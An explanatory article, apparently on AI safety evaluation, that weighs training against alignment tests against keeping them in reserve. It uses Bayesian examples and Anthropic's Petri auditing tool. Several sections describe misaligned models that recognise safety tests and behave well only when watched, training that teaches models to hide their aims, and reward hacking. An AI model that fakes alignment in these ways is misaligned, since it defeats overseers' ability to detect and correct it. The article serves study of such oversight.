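The two approaches apply very different amounts of selection. In the example, 18% of models pass, so accepting the first one that passes means choosing one out of 5.6 on average, which takes about 2.5 bits of information from the test. A training loss can use the test at every one of thousands of steps, and each gradient also gives the direction of change that would bring the model closer to passing.

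The test's value also depends on what the developer does after a rejection. If the developer discards the model and draws another idea at random, the next model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adjusts rejected models until they pass, a pass becomes weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose that, without changing any model's aims, the adjustments get the one rejected aligned model and half of the 81 rejected misaligned models through the test. The chance that a passing model is aligned then falls to about 17%. If all 81 get through, it falls to 10%.

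Even random retries are less reassuring if the ideas tend to succeed or fail together, as a commenter on MacDermott's post expects. Suppose either 19% or 1% of the ideas work, with equal probability, so the average is still 10%. A developer who keeps drawing ideas until a model passes will get an aligned one only 38% of the time. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is about 25%, because ten failures make it more likely that only 1% of the ideas work.

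Research agents don't choose ideas at random, but MacDermott thinks ordinary validation is still much closer to random retries than to gradient descent. The single-benchmark experiment is a reason not to rely on this. Its agents received only scores from the benchmark, not gradients, and still found a method that worked on the benchmark they were optimising for but not on two others.

### Why training on a safety test can still be better

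*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test may also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Write $A$ for an aligned model and $T$ for a passed test. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

In MacDermott's example, rejecting models gives odds of $9 \times \tfrac19 = 1$, or a probability of 50%. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless, so the first factor falls from 9 to 1. The odds are then 1.5, so training on the test is better. If the share had risen only to 30%, rejecting models would have been better.

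The reply suggests that training on a test is most likely to help early on, before a model's values have settled and while it is too weak to fake the answers. Later, the same training may only teach the model to hide its aims. In MacDermott's example, 82% of models fail, and few developers could afford to discard several training runs that cost billions of dollars each. For a developer who can afford only one run, the share of aligned models matters more than the quality of the final test. The reply recommends using good tests on cheap, disposable runs to find out which training ideas work.

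### Models that recognise the test

If the French tutor's students speak French only when she can hear them, they will pass every oral exam she sets. A model that recognises safety tests can pass them the same way, by behaving well only when tested. Suppose 30% of the misaligned models in MacDermott's example recognise the test and behave well, while the rest still fail 90% of the time. The share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to 37%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 21%, even though nobody has trained on the test.

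Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make audits harder to recognise. The developers rewrote the scenarios to remove avoidable clues, such as implausible users or an obviously planted temptation. They also added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite any unrealistic message before sending it. Some clues, such as giving a model unusual authority, are part of the scenario, and removing them would change what the audit measures.

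Among recent Claude models, rewriting and the classifier together reduced signs of recognition by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for rewriting alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested, though several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The developers read those transcripts and concluded that some models had missed the temptations, which were now less obvious.

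The developers revised the scenarios based on how often models said they were being tested. They expect the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but have no concrete evidence of how much. The changes could have removed the clues that models mention and left others that they notice but don't mention.

A later experiment from Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. The less realistic audits therefore don't seem to have missed much hacking, at least in that setting. The UK's AI Security Institute has also built on Petri, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a version that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

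### What to train on and what to keep back

The case for training on safety measures is that it can make models safer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on whether to train models against tools that read their written reasoning, argues that training on proxies for good behaviour can help produce it. The August study supports this, since methods that agents chose by their benchmark scores also reduced failures on hidden benchmarks and under audit. A developer who kept every good measure out of training would give up such improvements. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also says that iterating or even training against a detector is useful, and more useful the more robust the detector is.

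The argument for keeping some measures back is that a developer who trains on all of them can't tell whether training removed a fault or only the signs of it. The two positions are compatible if the developer trains on some measures and reserves others. But the reserved measures must be able to fail independently of the rest. MacDermott considers a pessimistic case in which only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass a test as misaligned ones. A model that passes one such test has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing five independent tests would raise that to 24%, but if all five had the same blind spot, the last four would add almost no evidence.

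Chen and colleagues made this division explicit in their main experiments. A monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data, and only the evaluator's user account could read the hidden benchmark. The division is less clear for Petri. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The August study then used Petri as the objective for training an early version of Opus 4.8. A good Petri score for a model trained that way would be weak evidence of safety unless other tests gave similar results.

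In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. This makes it harder for Anthropic to tailor the tool to its own models, but Petri is open source, so anyone can still train against it. Repeatedly using a reserved test's results to guide changes to a model can also make the test less independent, even if nobody trains on it directly. To measure how much independence remains, researchers could train a model against one detector and check whether the others still catch the bad behaviour that persists.
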